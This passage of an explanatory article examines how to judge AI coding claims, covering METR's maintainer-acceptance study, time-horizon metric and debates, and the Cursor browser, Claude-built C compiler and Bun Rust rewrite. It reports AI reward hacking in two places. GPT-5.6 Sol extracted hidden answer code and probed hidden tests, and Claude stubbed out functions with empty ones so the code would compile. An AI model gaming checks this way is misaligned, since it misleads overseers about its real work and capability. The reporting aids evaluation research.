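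The models had an important disadvantage in the study because they got a single attempt, while a human contributor whose patch is rejected normally reads the comments and tries again. METR therefore says that its result isn't evidence of a fundamental limit, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the style problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison. However, they ignored the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests, which favoured the models.

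METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. This finding is fragile, because the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time. None of the models is newer than 2025, so anyone who cites "half would be rejected" should give the date.

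### METR's time horizon

The problems in SWE-bench Verified are small. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. METR uses the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), to measure how models perform on longer work.

METR first pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually six. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs:

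$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$. A two-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it times, who don't know the project, to new employees or freelancers. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

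### "Fifty per cent is a low bar"

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. Alarmed posts spread on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that the main problem with these models is reliability, which a graph based on only 50% success does not address at all. He accepted that Mythos was much better at coding than earlier models.

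METR's formula can show how much this matters. Mythos had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours on the same chart. The first column of the table uses a curve drawn through its 50% and 80% horizons and extended beyond them. METR (2026) says that other reasonable curves could lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35% and double its 80% horizon. The second column uses a curve redrawn with both changes.

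| Success rate required | Task length, from the published figures | Task length, with both figures changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 10.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 1.9 hours |

Marcus is right that we can't tell from the chart how long a task Mythos can do reliably. It might be four minutes or two hours. For the same reason, nobody can use the chart to show that Mythos's reliable horizon is short. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no mistakes in the tasks themselves. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

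A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of about the same length as its time horizon, which was a little over two hours. The model always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who uses a model every day can learn to give it the kind of task it reliably completes.

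Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take a person 16 hours and an agent gets it right half the time. Trying the agent first saves six hours on average if checking takes two hours (0.5 × 16 − 2), but wastes two hours if checking takes ten. When nobody can check the result before it does harm, a 50% success rate is useless, and METR says that some tasks need at least 98%.

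### How to score a model that cheats

METR had a different problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

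| How METR treats an attempt with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule counts cheating as failure, though the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If METR counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

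The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who wants working software, because a program that passes its tests only by cheating is a failure. It is less useful for judging how dangerous the model could be, because a model that cheats by choice may have abilities it didn't use.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other models and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

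METR is cautious about individual figures in general. In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors noted that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He stands by the long-run trend because horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since 2019, so an error of a factor of two hardly changes the slope.

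*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about one working week. Models did much worse when success required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

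### A browser and a compiler

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and few people have an intuition for what 80% means. A web browser is easier to picture. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that its agents had built one from scratch by running for about a week and writing more than a million lines of code.

Programmers who downloaded the code soon reported that it did not compile, so they couldn't run it. They also found that it used existing open-source libraries for some of the work, including another browser project's libraries for reading web pages and their style rules. Cursor's chief executive had conceded in the announcement that the browser only partly worked and was far from matching established ones. The developers fixed the build within days, and outsiders could then open simple pages in the browser.

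The critics were right about the build, and "from scratch" was an exaggeration. But the repaired version showed that it was wrong to conclude the agents had produced nothing. The line count was the least useful part of the announcement, because a good browser could have fewer lines.

The following month Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who later helped to test Mythos, described a C compiler that 16 Claude agents had written. A compiler translates a programmer's code into processor instructions. This one had about 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000 in model use, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is a much harder test than opening a few web pages, because one wrong instruction can stop it from starting.

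Users quickly complained that the compiler failed on "Hello, world", the short program that beginners write first. On their machines, it couldn't find the standard files the program needs. This was embarrassing, but it was a set-up fault, not evidence that the compiler couldn't translate C.

The limits Carlini himself listed were more serious. The compiler relied on GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for one step in building a version of Linux that starts on ordinary PCs. The new compiler's programs ran more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations were turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, which suggests that the agents were struggling to maintain their own code.

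The agents had also used GCC to find mistakes in their compiler. They could compile most of the kernel with GCC and the remaining files with their own compiler, and if the result failed, their compiler had to have mishandled at least one of those files. They also had large test suites that people had built over decades. Few software projects have a finished program that already produces correct results to check against.

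The browser and the compiler were both experiments that no company depended on, so they had no users to find the faults that the developers' tests had missed.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. Programmers have to release memory themselves in Zig, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because somebody had forgotten to release it or had released it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

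Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. After one copy wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first one's reasoning. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

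Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5, so his account also advertises his employer's product. But it includes an unusual amount of detail suggesting that AI did not do everything.

Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust and wrote a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on the other 1,445. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, Claude got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the replacements stopped within hours.

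The tests are the strongest part of the evidence. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without any changes. Sumner says he merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform, and that nobody had removed or skipped any tests.

The tests still missed some regressions, which are features that worked before the translation and broke afterwards. Sumner lists 19 known ones. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, necessary code was inside Rust's `debug_assert!`, which removes its contents from the version that users get, so the feature worked only in the developers' test version. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19.

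He also concedes that about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where Rust's compiler does not enforce all of its usual memory rules. Some of this is unavoidable because Bun depends on large C and C++ libraries, but he expects the share to fall. The translation has reduced the risk of memory errors but has not removed it.

Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, responded in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, where he recalls that Sumner used to jump into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, which led to mediocre engineering. That could help explain why the Zig version had so many memory errors, but it isn't evidence of whether the Rust version works. Willison (2026), who has no stake in either language, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

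The best answer to doubts about the code is that people used it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, which had not yet been released to the public. Another company, Prisma, launched a test service on the Rust version, which it said had fixed a memory leak and a connection problem.

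Sumner found that after building the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The new version was also 2% to 5% faster in most of his tests and about 20% smaller on Linux and Windows, though some of the size reduction came from separate work by his team.

"Eleven days" is accurate for the time from start to merge. It took about six weeks to reach the first release of Claude Code that used the result, and the new Bun was still available only as a preview when Sumner published his account in July. In between, the team did 11 rounds of security review and fixed the regressions. Six weeks is the more useful figure for planning a similar project.

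The comparison with three engineers working for a year also shouldn't be read as a saving of three salaries, since Sumner says that his team would never have spent that year and would have gone on fixing bugs one at a time. The project produced a more stable program that would otherwise not have existed, and its value depends on how much that stability is worth to Bun's users.

### Questions to ask about a showpiece

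These three projects suggest six questions. None of them requires the reader to understand the code.

1. **Does it build?** Somebody outside the company should be able to download the code and run it on an ordinary computer. Cursor's browser failed this test at first, and it took outsiders very little time to find out.

2. **Who wrote the tests?** If the agents wrote them, the tests may repeat the agents' misunderstandings. Bun's tests existed before the Rust version did, so Claude couldn't have fitted them to its own mistakes. It is also worth asking whether anyone deleted a test that failed.

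3. **Was there a reference program to copy?** Claude had the complete Zig version of Bun in front of it, and the compiler agents could compare their results with GCC's. Success in these conditions is good evidence that AI can translate or reproduce software. It is much weaker evidence that AI can design a program when nobody has yet decided what it should do.

4. **What did people do?** Sumner chose the method, wrote the guide with Claude and corrected the process for 11 days. He had also written the original program. A team without such a person should expect a worse result, even with the same model.

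5. **What did it cost?** The total should include failed attempts and the time that people spent supervising and repairing the work. The $165,000 covers the model's use before the merge, but not Sumner's time or the weeks of review afterwards.

6. **Is anyone maintaining it a few months later?** A program has to survive new features, security reports and changes in the software around it. The compiler was already becoming hard to extend when Carlini stopped. Bun's developers say that the Rust code feels familiar because it follows the Zig code so closely, which is encouraging, but they wrote that less than two months after the merge.
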